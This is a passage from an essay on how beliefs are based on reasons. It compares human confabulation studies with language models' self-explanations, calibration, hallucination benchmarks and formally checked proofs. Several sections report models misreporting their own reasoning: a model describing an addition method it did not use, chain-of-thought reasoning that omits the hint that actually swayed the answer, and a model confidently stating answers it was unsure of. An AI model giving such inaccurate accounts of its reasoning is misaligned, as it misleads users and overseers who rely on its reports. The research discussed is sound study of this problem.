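The disagreement depends on what basing requires. On causal theories, the reason has to produce the belief or sustain it. Marshall Swain proposed that a reason also counts if it would have done so in the absence of the actual cause, which makes it easier to count the lawyer's belief as based on his argument. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes another account, on which a belief is based on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief when they lose that reason. The lawyer would fail this test, because he would still trust the cards if someone found a flaw in his argument.

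A belief isn't necessarily based on everything that helped cause it, though. In an example of Alvin Plantinga's, a man is so rattled by suddenly seeing Sylvia that he drops his tea and scalds his leg. Seeing her helped cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't part of his evidence for that belief. Training texts can affect a model in a similar way. The article about a busy architect made a model more likely to answer "1742" about a chapel the article never mentions, but nobody would call the article the model's reason for that date.

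### What people say about their reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often give unreliable answers when asked what their beliefs are based on. They asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position when explaining the choice. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

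In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs, some of which were meant to prompt a particular answer later. For example, "ocean–moon" was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the frequency of the intended answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they gave reasons such as Tide being the best-known detergent or the one their mothers used.

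Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them. In another experiment that supports this, they gave students a distressing passage from a John Updike novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the version without it predicted much the same effect. Since both groups made similar mistakes, they were probably relying on a shared theory about what makes writing moving.

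On this view, an explanation can be accurate, but only because the theory happens to be right. The view also predicts that people will have less to say when they have no theory to apply. Nisbett and Wilson borrow an example from the psychologist George Miller. When someone is asked for his mother's maiden name, he answers at once. If he is then asked how he came up with it, he usually says that it just came to him. For a fact recalled from long ago, this may be the most accurate answer he can give.

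The experiments have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out themselves. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. The position of the stockings may have been only one of several causes, so a shopper who named another cause might have been right. Some people may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Later critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and a reanalysis of a related study found evidence that people did have some access to their own mental processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics are wrong about what we should expect introspection to reveal in the stocking case. A shopper who says that one pair felt finer may be reporting her judgment correctly without knowing why the last pair she handled felt that way.

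Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) remarked in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that no experimental programme had followed up *Telling More Than We Can Know*, although it was perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies. Their method, *choice blindness*, makes it easier to show that an explanation is false. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first choice blindness experiment. Participants saw pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the rejected photograph instead.

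Participants did not point out 87% of these swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected when the experiment ended. Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers also compared the language people used to explain real and swapped choices, including how certain, specific and emotional it was, and found no significant difference. A listener could not have used these qualities to tell an explanation of a real choice from an invented explanation.

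But people who say nothing may still have noticed. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, repeated the experiment on a computer, without card tricks, and recorded participants' pupil size. In the main version, 41 people chose between pairs of photographs, and on eight occasions each was later shown the one they hadn't chosen. They mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants picked out 84% of the swapped pairs from a sheet of all the pictures, while wrongly picking only about 3% of the others. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they hadn't mentioned.

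Ten people never mentioned a swap during the experiment. Afterwards, nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing a picture they hadn't chosen. Grassi and colleagues gave people five seconds to look at each picture before they spoke, so the swap may have been easier to detect than in the original experiment, where skilled sleight of hand made it hard to suspect. Even so, some of these people knew what they had chosen and were being cooperative, so inventing a reason doesn't always show that someone missed the swap.

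### What models say about theirs

A false explanation from a language model is ambiguous in the same way, but researchers can look at the computation behind the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. Two paths through the network run in parallel. One estimates that the sum is somewhere in the nineties, and the other computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

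This is the method schools teach, and Claude must have seen many descriptions of it in training. Claude learned to add by predicting sums and to explain addition by predicting people's explanations, and nothing in this kind of training makes the explanation match the method. Claude's account is therefore much like the ones Nisbett and Wilson collected. Such accounts can be partly right by luck. When Gemini described how it wrote its poem about elephants, it mentioned choosing a simple rhyme scheme. Comșa and Shanahan allow that this part of a largely imitated account could correspond to something real, because the rhymes in the first lines influenced the later ones.

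Claude wrongly describes how it got the answer, but carrying the 1 does prove that 36 + 59 = 95. Like the lawyer, Claude has a sound argument for an answer it reached in a different way.

Models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives the reasoning a chance to affect the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models mention in this reasoning what influenced their answers. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer or worked examples in which the right answer was always "A". The hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the hint.

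*Reasoning models* are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked such models the same questions with and without a hint. When a model switched to the answer the hint pointed to, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones.

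A model can use a hint that gives away the answer without writing anything down, because the hint takes no working out. Later in 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that when a hint was too complicated to use without working through it, the written reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used it. This is reassuring about long calculations, but much less so about recalled facts, such as a date for the Eiffel Tower. A model can recall a date without writing any steps, so the explanation it gives afterwards is the kind least likely to reveal what produced the answer.

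### Whether a new reason can replace a lost one

An explanation that is wrong about how a belief was formed may still be useful from now on. On many causal theories, a reason can support a belief that it did not create. If the Sally who read the tabloid later studies a good nutrition textbook and comes to rely on it, her belief that broccoli is healthy is justified from then on, even though she has not recovered her original source. Goldman can agree with Feldman and Conee about this, because a reliable process now sustains the belief.

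The new reason has to support the belief, however. Suppose the chatbot answers "1889" from memory, then searches the web and cites a museum's page that gives the same date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a belief with more than one support to a table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the middle, which would hold the table up if someone removed the other four. The museum's page might likewise be able to sustain the chatbot's answer without the memory, or it might not.

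One way to find out is to change the year on the page to 1887. If the chatbot still answers "1889" and still cites the page, its answer did not depend on the page. The small models in *Cited but Unused* did this with most of the claims they took from memory. But a model that keeps to 1889 and explains that the page must contain a misprint has weighed the page against other information, as a well-informed person would.

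A retrieved document also leaves one question about the lost source unanswered, which is whether the two are independent. Suppose that a model has no idea whether the tower opened in 1887 or 1889, and that any source it consults is right 90% of the time. One source that says 1889 makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of that date. If a second source agrees and its errors are independent, the odds multiply:

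9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or about 98.8%

If the second source copied the first, the odds stay at 9 to 1, or 90%. Now suppose the first source is whatever the model learned from in training and the second is the museum's page. If the model learned the date from that page, or from a copy of it, reading the page again adds no further evidence. A model that can't trace its source can't tell which figure applies. The page can justify the belief by itself, but how much it confirms what the model already thought depends on where that belief came from.

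Recalculation avoids this difficulty. If a model recalls that 17 × 23 = 391, it can work out that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 3 = 51, and add the two. The result would be just as well supported if the model had first seen 391 on a hoax page.

A much harder example comes from July 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns functions built from polynomials that move the points of a space. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* explains that the *Jacobian determinant* of such a function measures whether it flattens or folds the space near a point. Under the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function must reverse the first one.

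To refute it, one needs a function F whose determinant is a non-zero constant and two different points, p and q, that F sends to the same place:

F(p) = F(q), although p ≠ q

No function can reverse F, because it would have to send that one place back to both p and q. Mathematicians had failed to find such an F since 1939, but checking one only takes algebra. Alpöge's formula was short enough to post on X, and according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, others had verified it by the next morning. They could do the algebra without knowing how the model had helped to find the formula, which Inc. Russia reported Anthropic had not yet disclosed.

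### A proof whose origin no longer matters

A long proof is harder to check by hand, but a computer can check it if someone writes it in a formal language. In December 2026, Anthropic published such a proof for the *invariant subspace problem*. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. A subspace is *invariant* if the operator never moves a point out of it. When a globe spins, for example, its axis is invariant. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions (at least two), every operator has an invariant subspace other than the single point zero and the whole space. The problem asks whether the same holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, such as the space of infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. In symbols, with T for a bounded operator on the space H, it asks whether there is always a closed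 subspace M such that

T(M) ⊆ M, where M ≠ {0} and M ≠ H

An internal Claude model solved the invariant subspace problem by constructing an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) describes what Anthropic has disclosed about the proof's origin. The model found the proof on November 14, nine days after reading a construction from an OpenAI result on a related but easier problem. That reading is on record because it happened while the model was working. Nobody could list the training texts that also contributed, but the proof would be no weaker if one of them had been a bad textbook.

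The history of the invariant subspace problem shows how little a good source can guarantee in mathematics. In 2013 two specialists, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen, announced a proof that the answer for Hilbert spaces was yes. Within days someone found a gap in the proof, which Gallardo and Cowen couldn't close, and they withdrew the paper. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had constructed a counterexample for a wider class of spaces in the 1980s, also argued that the answer for Hilbert spaces was yes. Someone judging only by an author's record would have had good reason to believe him.

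Machine checking replaces trust in the author with trust in other things. The proof checker, Lean, accepts a theorem only if each step of its proof follows from earlier ones, but no program confirms that the formal theorem matches what the mathematicians meant. Matemáticas y sus fronteras notes that Anthropic lists several differences between the formal version and the paper, including a factor of two in one estimate. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an attempt to check the formal statement's meaning. The auditors expanded the statement into basic definitions and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces. They also removed the word "closed" from the theorem, which makes it false, and the proof failed, as it should.

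The checker can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security firm got Lean to accept a very short, invalid proof of the theorem in September 2026. For a tiny piece of text starting at an impossibly distant position, Lean's logical definition returned nothing, but its compiled code returned the whole text. Anything can be proved from this contradiction. The fault lay outside Lean's *kernel*, the small core that checks the steps, and Lean's list of the proof's assumptions included an extra one about trusting the compiler. The auditors of the invariant subspace proof searched the 55,855 items it depends on and found only the three standard assumptions. They also ran the proof through three separate checkers, so a fault in one would be unlikely to matter.

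Someone who knows only that the checkers accepted the proof has an excellent reason to believe the theorem but may have no idea why it is true. In a 2026 lecture reported in OKdiario's *Los matemáticos avisan*, the mathematician Terence Tao said that an important result might soon be proved and verified without anyone being able to understand it. Humans can, however, understand the invariant subspace proof, which is five pages long. Anthropic's researchers have read and confirmed it, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea has published an explanation.

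A future chatbot will probably learn from its training data that the answer is no. Its belief will then be based on reports of a proof rather than the proof itself, like the belief of Hila's student who accepts transfinite numbers because mathematicians do. But the chatbot could open the files and run a checker, and after that it would not matter which reports it had learned from.

### When only more testimony is available

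A language model cannot derive the opening date of the Eiffel Tower from mathematics alone. It can reason that the tower was built for a fair marking the centenary of the French Revolution and that 1789 + 100 = 1889, but it knows about the fair and the Revolution only because people wrote about them. Photographs, newspapers and the builders' accounts would be better evidence than an encyclopaedia, but the model would still be relying on someone to have preserved, copied and dated them correctly. The best it can do is find more testimony and weigh it correctly.

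Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested how models weigh new evidence. If H is a claim and E is a piece of evidence, then E supports H when P(H | E) > P(H), counts against it when P(H | E) < P(H), and is irrelevant when the two are equal. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of supporting text, and had the models state their confidence in their answers. These are the averages for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 200 questions of each type:

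| Text supplied | Science: confidence | Science: correct | Arithmetic: confidence | Arithmetic: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% | 92.4% | 24.0% |
| Good evidence | 98.6% | 91.5% | 99.1% | 97.0% |
| Irrelevant | 86.1% | 70.0% | 89.0% | 19.5% |
| Conflicting with the right answer | 87.5% | 67.5% | 88.3% | 16.5% |
| Right answer, bad reasons | 90.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 54.0% |

Good evidence raised both confidence and accuracy. Irrelevant text should have made no difference to confidence, but lowered it about as much as conflicting text did. The comparison tests the rule imperfectly, because the researchers measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave. If a conflicting text leads a model to switch answers, its confidence in the new answer doesn't measure how much it still believes the old one.

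The text in the last row gave the right answer but based it on guesswork, vague memory or faulty working. On the science questions, this text raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 15 points, so the model was often taking its answer from a text that gave no good reason for it. Its confidence fell slightly, which may mean that it detected the weakness. In arithmetic, when the text contained false steps that conflicted with the right answer, GPT-3.5's confidence rose from 74.0% to 93.1% while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%.

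Kim and colleagues also varied the quality of evidence that contained the right answer, for instance by attributing it to an authoritative source or an anonymous post. The models' stated confidence rose with stronger evidence, but their accuracy didn't always improve. More recent models also favour credible sources, but Schuster and colleagues found that repetition can reverse this preference. A model that responds this way treats copies as independent evidence, as if reading the same testimony twice could raise the odds from 9:1 to 81:1.

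## How far confidence can stand in for a known source

A chatbot that can't name the source of a date may still be able to give a confidence level for it. If the chatbot's answers are right about 95% of the time when it gives 95% confidence, its users have a good reason to accept a date given with that confidence without knowing where it came from. Similarly, Sally wouldn't need the name of the newspaper if she could tell that her belief about broccoli had a 93% chance of being true rather than 39%.

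Knowing the source of a belief would still be useful if that source turned out to be unreliable, like the history textbook Brown had learned from. If a model has 95% confidence in each date, that confidence doesn't distinguish the dates that came from a faulty source from the rest.

### Three kinds of confidence

*Token probability* is the probability a model gives to the next piece of text, such as "1889" after "The Eiffel Tower opened in". It measures how likely the words are, not how likely they are to be true, so a model may give a high probability to the myth that humans use only a tenth of their brains. The probability of an answer can also be split among different wordings. If a model gives 55% to "1889", 25% to "March 1889" and 15% to "the spring of 1889", it gives 95% to the year, but no wording gets more than 55%.

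Long answers have another problem, because the probabilities of their tokens multiply. Three tokens at 90% each give 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Ye and colleagues correct for length in their *LUMOS* study by taking the geometric mean, which for n tokens is

normalised probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

and brings the three-token answer back to 90%.

*Stated confidence* is what the model writes about its certainty, such as "I'm 95% sure". The model generates these words the same way as any others, so they may not match the probability it gave to the answer.

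The third kind is a *judgement of its own answer*. Researchers show the model a question with the answer it gave and ask whether the answer is correct, or they ask beforehand whether it knows the answer. They can count the replies or look at the probabilities behind them. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, calculate

confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

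so a model that gives 60% to "yes" and 20% to "no" has a confidence of 75%.

How confident a model sounds can differ from how sure it is. In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches the share of answers that are correct. For every level of confidence c,

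P(correct | confidence = c) = c

*Discrimination* is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so that the right ones get higher confidence. A model can have either without the other. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right:

| | Confidence in the 70 right answers | Confidence in the 30 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 70% |
| Model B | 60% | 50% |

Model A gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Model B gives 60% confidence to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one. It is badly calibrated, but anyone who noticed the pattern could use its confidence to separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Researchers call this property discrimination and often measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has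 higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Model A scores 50%, which is no better than chance, and Model B scores 100%.

Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. Replacing Model B's 60% with 100% and its 50% with 0% would correct its calibration, but relabelling Model A's confidence levels in the same way would not separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

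### From answering to declining

The best-known early study of whether language models can judge their own answers is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). It found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. When models wrote an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true, their estimates were better if they had first seen several of their own attempts at the question. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of question, but the predictions were less well calibrated there.

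Many recent tests let a model decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions from fields such as law, health and business, and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. In late 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of right answers, 68%, with a net score of 46. The published scores imply roughly these results:

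| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Right, out of all right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |

A full answer from Gemini is therefore more likely to be right, although Claude answers more of the questions correctly. Gemini also declines far more often, so this doesn't show that it is better at telling which of its answers are right. Claude might be just as accurate if it withheld its least confident answers.

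The benchmark's *hallucination rate* has the same ambiguity. Artificial Analysis defines it as the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct. The rate is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and about 69% (22/32) for Claude Fable 5.1, even though Claude is wrong on only 22% of the questions. A model that answered every question and got 99% of them right would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

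How often a model should decline depends on the cost of a mistake. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point and declining earns nothing, then a model with probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

points from answering, so it should answer when p is above 50%. If a wrong answer costs nothing, it should always guess. OpenAI argued in 2025 that most tests encourage guessing for this reason. IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* describes one of OpenAI's examples, in which the model o4-mini seemed more accurate than a smaller GPT-5 model on a factual test, but guessed far more often and was wrong 75% of the time.

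Newer models don't always decline to answer more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share weights, reports that Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 on an earlier version of the benchmark. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was about the same. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the benchmark than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%, because it answered more often when uncertain.

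Developers' own figures can also change. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found, from archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement, that the model's reported hallucination rate had changed from 4.2% to 2% in about three hours. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers gave its best estimate of the models' performance. A user who wants to rely on a model's record instead of its sources needs to know how that record was measured.

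### When a familiar name is mistaken for knowledge

Whether a model answers a question may depend partly on how familiar the subject is. In 2024, Javier Ferrando, Oscar Balcells Obeso and colleagues studied Google's open Gemma 2 models. They found internal features that became active when a question named a film, city, song or basketball player the model could recall facts about, and others that became active for unfamiliar names. Strengthening the "known" features led the model to make up facts about unfamiliar people, while strengthening the "unknown" ones led it to decline questions it could normally answer.

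In 2025 the Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers found a similar mechanism in the same model. By default, a group of features pushed Claude towards saying it couldn't answer, and a familiar name suppressed those features. So Claude named the sport Michael Jordan plays but declined to name one for Michael Batkin, a name the researchers had made up. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, Claude said that Batkin played chess.

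However, a model may recognise a name without having the information to answer a question about it. When the researchers asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he had not written. They think the familiar name suppressed the default refusal even though Claude didn't have the information it needed. A model could make the same mistake about the date of a chapel in Paris if it recognises the city but has no information about the date.

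Familiarity is a rough sign of what a model was trained on, since a name is usually familiar because the training text discussed it. But that text may not have included the fact in question, or may have been wrong. If a thousand websites repeated the hoax about the nonexistent museum, the museum's name would become familiar too.

People use similar shortcuts. Park and colleagues note that people may report low confidence on questions that look difficult, whether or not they know the answers. This can make their confidence more accurate overall, because questions that look hard often are. But a stranger could make the same guess from the questions alone.

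### Facts the model had read and facts it could not have read

To find out whether confidence depends on training, we need to know what the training data contained. *LUMOS* uses OLMo 2 models of 7, 13 and 32 billion weights, whose training data is public. The researchers had another language model write four-option multiple-choice questions from web pages and academic papers in that data. They took facts the models hadn't seen from a news quiz and Wikipedia articles about events after March 25, 2025, when the last of the models came out.

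Each model answered every question eleven times, once by choosing its most probable answer and ten times with some randomness. Its *consistency* is the share of the eleven answers that went to its most common choice. The researchers also showed the model each answer and asked whether it was correct. These are the results when the models answered without examples or written reasoning:

| Model size | Facts | Answers right | Consistency | Self-judgements right |
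|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Academic, seen | 75.5% | 86.8% | 28.0% |
| 7 billion | Current events, unseen | 32.9% | 73.0% | 66.3% |
| 13 billion | Academic, seen | 79.8% | 91.1% | 62.5% |
| 13 billion | Current events, unseen | 36.4% | 71.1% | 48.4% |
| 32 billion | Academic, seen | 83.0% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| 32 billion | Current events, unseen | 43.8% | 79.8% | 53.5% |

The largest model did almost the same on the news quiz as on current events, getting 43.6% of its answers and 54.8% of its self-judgements right. Its consistency on the quiz was 78.7%, so it often repeated a wrong answer. All eleven answers come from the same weights, so they aren't independent, and their agreement is poor evidence of reliability.

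Ye and colleagues conclude that the largest model can judge its own answers about facts it has seen, but that this ability collapses on unseen facts. Their abstract reports 83% and 49%, which don't match any single model in the table. The 49% may come from the middle-sized model, or both figures may come from the largest model when it reasoned step by step. It then scored 83.6% on the academic questions and between 49% and 50% on the unseen ones.

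The smallest model shows the opposite pattern, judging its own answers much more accurately on unseen facts. The researchers attribute this to indiscriminate overconfidence, but the scores fit a model that nearly always rejects its own answers. If it had called every answer incorrect, it would have scored 24.5% on its academic answers and 67.1% on its answers about current events, close to its actual scores of 28.0% and 66.3%.

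The same check weakens the result for the largest model. Its self-judgements on the academic questions were right 83.8% of the time, but they would have been right 83.0% of the time if it had endorsed every answer. On questions about things that appear exactly once in the training data, it answered 68.2% correctly and correctly judged 67.0% of its answers. For the most frequently mentioned things, the figures were 92.2% and 92.3%. We can't tell from these scores alone whether the model was distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't examine how often the models chose each verdict.

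The comparison is also uneven because the researchers filtered only the unseen questions, keeping those that all three models got wrong every time when they weren't shown the options. Without the filter, the largest model's self-judgements were right 66.9% of the time on the news quiz and 64.3% on current events. Both figures are well below 83.8%, but "collapse" overstates the drop.

Written reasoning didn't help much. On the news quiz, it raised the probability the smallest model gave to the right answer from 28.2% to 52.8%, but the model's accuracy fell from 33.9% to 31.7%. The researchers see the higher probability as a misleading signal of confidence. However, when the model wrote out its reasoning, they calculated the probability over the reasoning as well as the answer. A model usually gives high probability to sentences it has just written, so their method may explain the rise.

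The models may also have had more information than they used. On questions about things mentioned only once in training, a classifier that read the smallest model's activations picked the right option 75.7% of the time, compared with 53.6% for the model itself. On the unseen news quiz, the two were about equal, at 34.6% and 33.9%. The classifier was trained on labelled examples, so it might have learned how the other language model tended to phrase correct options. But if it was detecting information in the model, better training might enable the model to use that information.

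### What a model's endorsement is worth

Suppose the largest model says that one of its answers is correct. How likely is it to be right? Let a be the share of its answers that are right and s the share of its judgements that are right. The published figures don't separate its mistakes about right answers from its mistakes about wrong ones, so suppose it is equally good at judging both. By Bayes' theorem,

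P(right | endorsed) = a × s / (a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − s))

For academic facts it has seen, a is about 0.83 and s about 0.84:

0.83 × 0.84 / (0.83 × 0.84 + 0.17 × 0.16) = 0.697 / 0.724 ≈ 96%

For unseen facts, a is about 0.44 and s about 0.54:

0.44 × 0.54 / (0.44 × 0.54 + 0.56 × 0.46) = 0.238 / 0.495 ≈ 48%

Now suppose a question is equally likely to concern a seen or an unseen fact, and the model can't tell which. An endorsement then means

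(0.697 + 0.238) / (0.724 + 0.495) ≈ 77%

The 77% figure is above the midpoint of 96% and 48% because the model endorses its answers more often when it has seen the facts. A model that reports 77% would be calibrated over the whole mixture, but too cautious about the facts it had read and far too confident about the rest. Someone who could look up whether a fact was in the training data would replace the 77% with 96% if it was and 48% if it wasn't.

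The result also depends on what share of the questions concern unseen facts. If only one in twenty did, an endorsement would imply a probability of about 95%. Deciding which questions to count raises the generality problem again for the model's self-judgements.

The 96% depends heavily on the assumption about errors. Out of 100 answers about seen facts, 83 are right and 17 are wrong, and 84 of the model's judgements of those answers are correct. If the model endorses all 83 right answers, it rejects only one wrong answer and endorses the other 16, so 83 of its 99 endorsed answers are right, or about 84%. If it endorses only 67 of the right answers, it must reject all 17 wrong ones, so 100% of its endorsed answers are right. The published figures are consistent with anything between 84% and 100%.

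The result for the filtered unseen facts is firmer. Out of 100 answers, 44 are right and 56 are wrong, and the model judges 54 of them correctly. If it endorses k right answers, it must reject 54 − k wrong ones, so it endorses the other 56 − (54 − k) = k + 2 wrong answers. Whatever k is, the model endorses two more wrong answers than right ones, so an endorsed answer is less than 50% likely to be right.

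With the unfiltered questions and the original assumption, an endorsement implies a probability of about 59% on the news quiz and 73% on current events. It then gives some support, though both figures are still below 96%.

A model can sometimes tell that it hasn't seen a fact. If it knows that its training data ends in June 2026, it can expect not to know who won an election that November. But it can't infer from that date that the training texts left out an old chapel.

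### Training a model to judge its own knowledge

Models can learn something about the extent of what they know. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) invented thousands of diarists and wrote between one and eight diary entries for each. They trained models on every entry as a separate document, and on examples in which the model had to recall all of a person's entries in order. Then they asked the models for the entries of people not in those examples. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every entry, without mistakes or additions.

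No entry stated how many entries its diary had, so a model had to combine information from several documents and stop at the right point. Small models recalled a seemingly random number of entries. Models with enough weights, trained on enough diarists, learned to recall the right number, though how soon this happened differed between the three model families. These larger models found long diaries no harder than short ones.

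All the models did better when the researchers put each person's entries into a single document, so combining scattered information was part of the difficulty. Real training texts are harder still because they don't have a person's name and a number at the top. And a model that could recall exactly five entries could not tell whether the diarist had lied in them.

Park and colleagues trained models to judge whether they know an answer. They asked a model a factual question, such as which city the actor David Soul comes from, and asked in a separate conversation whether it knew the answer, so that it couldn't simply stick to an answer it had just given. They scored the results with d′, the statistic used in the experiments on who supplied a word. Here it compares how often a model claimed to know the answer for questions it got right and for questions it got wrong.

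Their results for commercial models from 2025 show why this is better than counting correct self-judgements. Gemini 3 Flash's claims about whether it knew the answer matched its results 90.7% of the time, compared with 81.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Gemini answered 92.7% of the questions correctly and claimed to know nearly all the answers. The published figures imply that it claimed to know about 97% of the answers it got right and 88% of those it got wrong. Claude claimed to know about 84% of those it got right and just over half of those it got wrong. Claude therefore discriminated better between its right and wrong answers, with a d′ of 0.95 against Gemini's 0.68. It was also underconfident, since it was right about 82% of the time when it said it didn't know.

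For training, Park and colleagues used small open models. They made many copies of a model, changed each one's weights slightly at random, and tested every copy on pairs of questions. They then moved the original weights towards the changes that had worked best, and repeated the process. Each pair of answers earned points as follows:

| | Claimed to know | Claimed not to know |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 2 | 1 |
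| Answer wrong | 0 | 1 |

If the scoring had rewarded only accurate claims about whether the model knew the answer, a model could have got a perfect score by answering every question wrongly and saying it didn't know. Under the actual scoring, that model would get one point per question, while a model that answered correctly and recognised that its answer was correct would get two.

The training raised the d′ of Qwen2.5 3B, a model with 3 billion weights, from 0.29 to 1.02, higher than that of any commercial model tested. The improvement also carried over to a format not used in training, in which the model could reply "I don't know" instead of answering. The model chose appropriately between answering and declining 59.9% of the time before training and 78.1% afterwards.

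These results rule out a general habit of saying yes, which would give a d′ of zero. But the model may still have learned to recognise hard questions. Another model could do that too, so a high d′ doesn't by itself show privileged self-access.

Park and colleagues tested whether the model was relying on familiar names from pretraining. They taught a smaller model half of a set of questions and answers about invented events, then used only ordinary trivia to train it to judge what it knew. Its d′ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65. No name in these questions could have been familiar from pretraining, so they conclude that the model was using its own knowledge.

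But studying half of the questions could have made them familiar to the model. It answered about 51% of all the questions correctly, which suggests that it got most of the studied half right and most of the other half wrong. Its confidence could then have depended on whether it recognised the question. A better test would also train the model on wrong answers to some questions, so that it recognised those questions but answered them incorrectly. If its confidence was just as high on those, it would reflect whether the question had appeared in training rather than whether the answer was true.

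Park and colleagues point out that people who recall where they learned a fact can also use the source to judge how far to trust it. The researchers suggest that models may need more sophisticated memory systems to judge their own knowledge as well as people do.

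## Whether a model can establish its own reliability

Park and colleagues could measure how well their models judged their own knowledge because they had an answer key. A model working from memory has none. It may believe that language models usually get famous dates right, but it learned this from its training texts, just as it learned the dates. That opens the way to a sceptical argument about everything it believes:

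1. Training that the model can't inspect produced its beliefs.
2. A model that learns this has a reason to doubt those beliefs, unless it has independent grounds for thinking that the training was good.
3. Any grounds it has came from the same training, so they aren't independent.
4. So the model should suspend judgement about everything it believes.

Premise 1 is roughly true of parametric knowledge. A model could read a description of its training data if someone put one in its context, but the Britannica model and the copy model show how little it could learn about that data by examining itself. The conclusion is stronger than the premises support, because a reason for doubt may call only for somewhat less confidence. The main dispute is over premises 2 and 3, and philosophers have argued about a human version of premise 2 for decades.

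### The influence of an education

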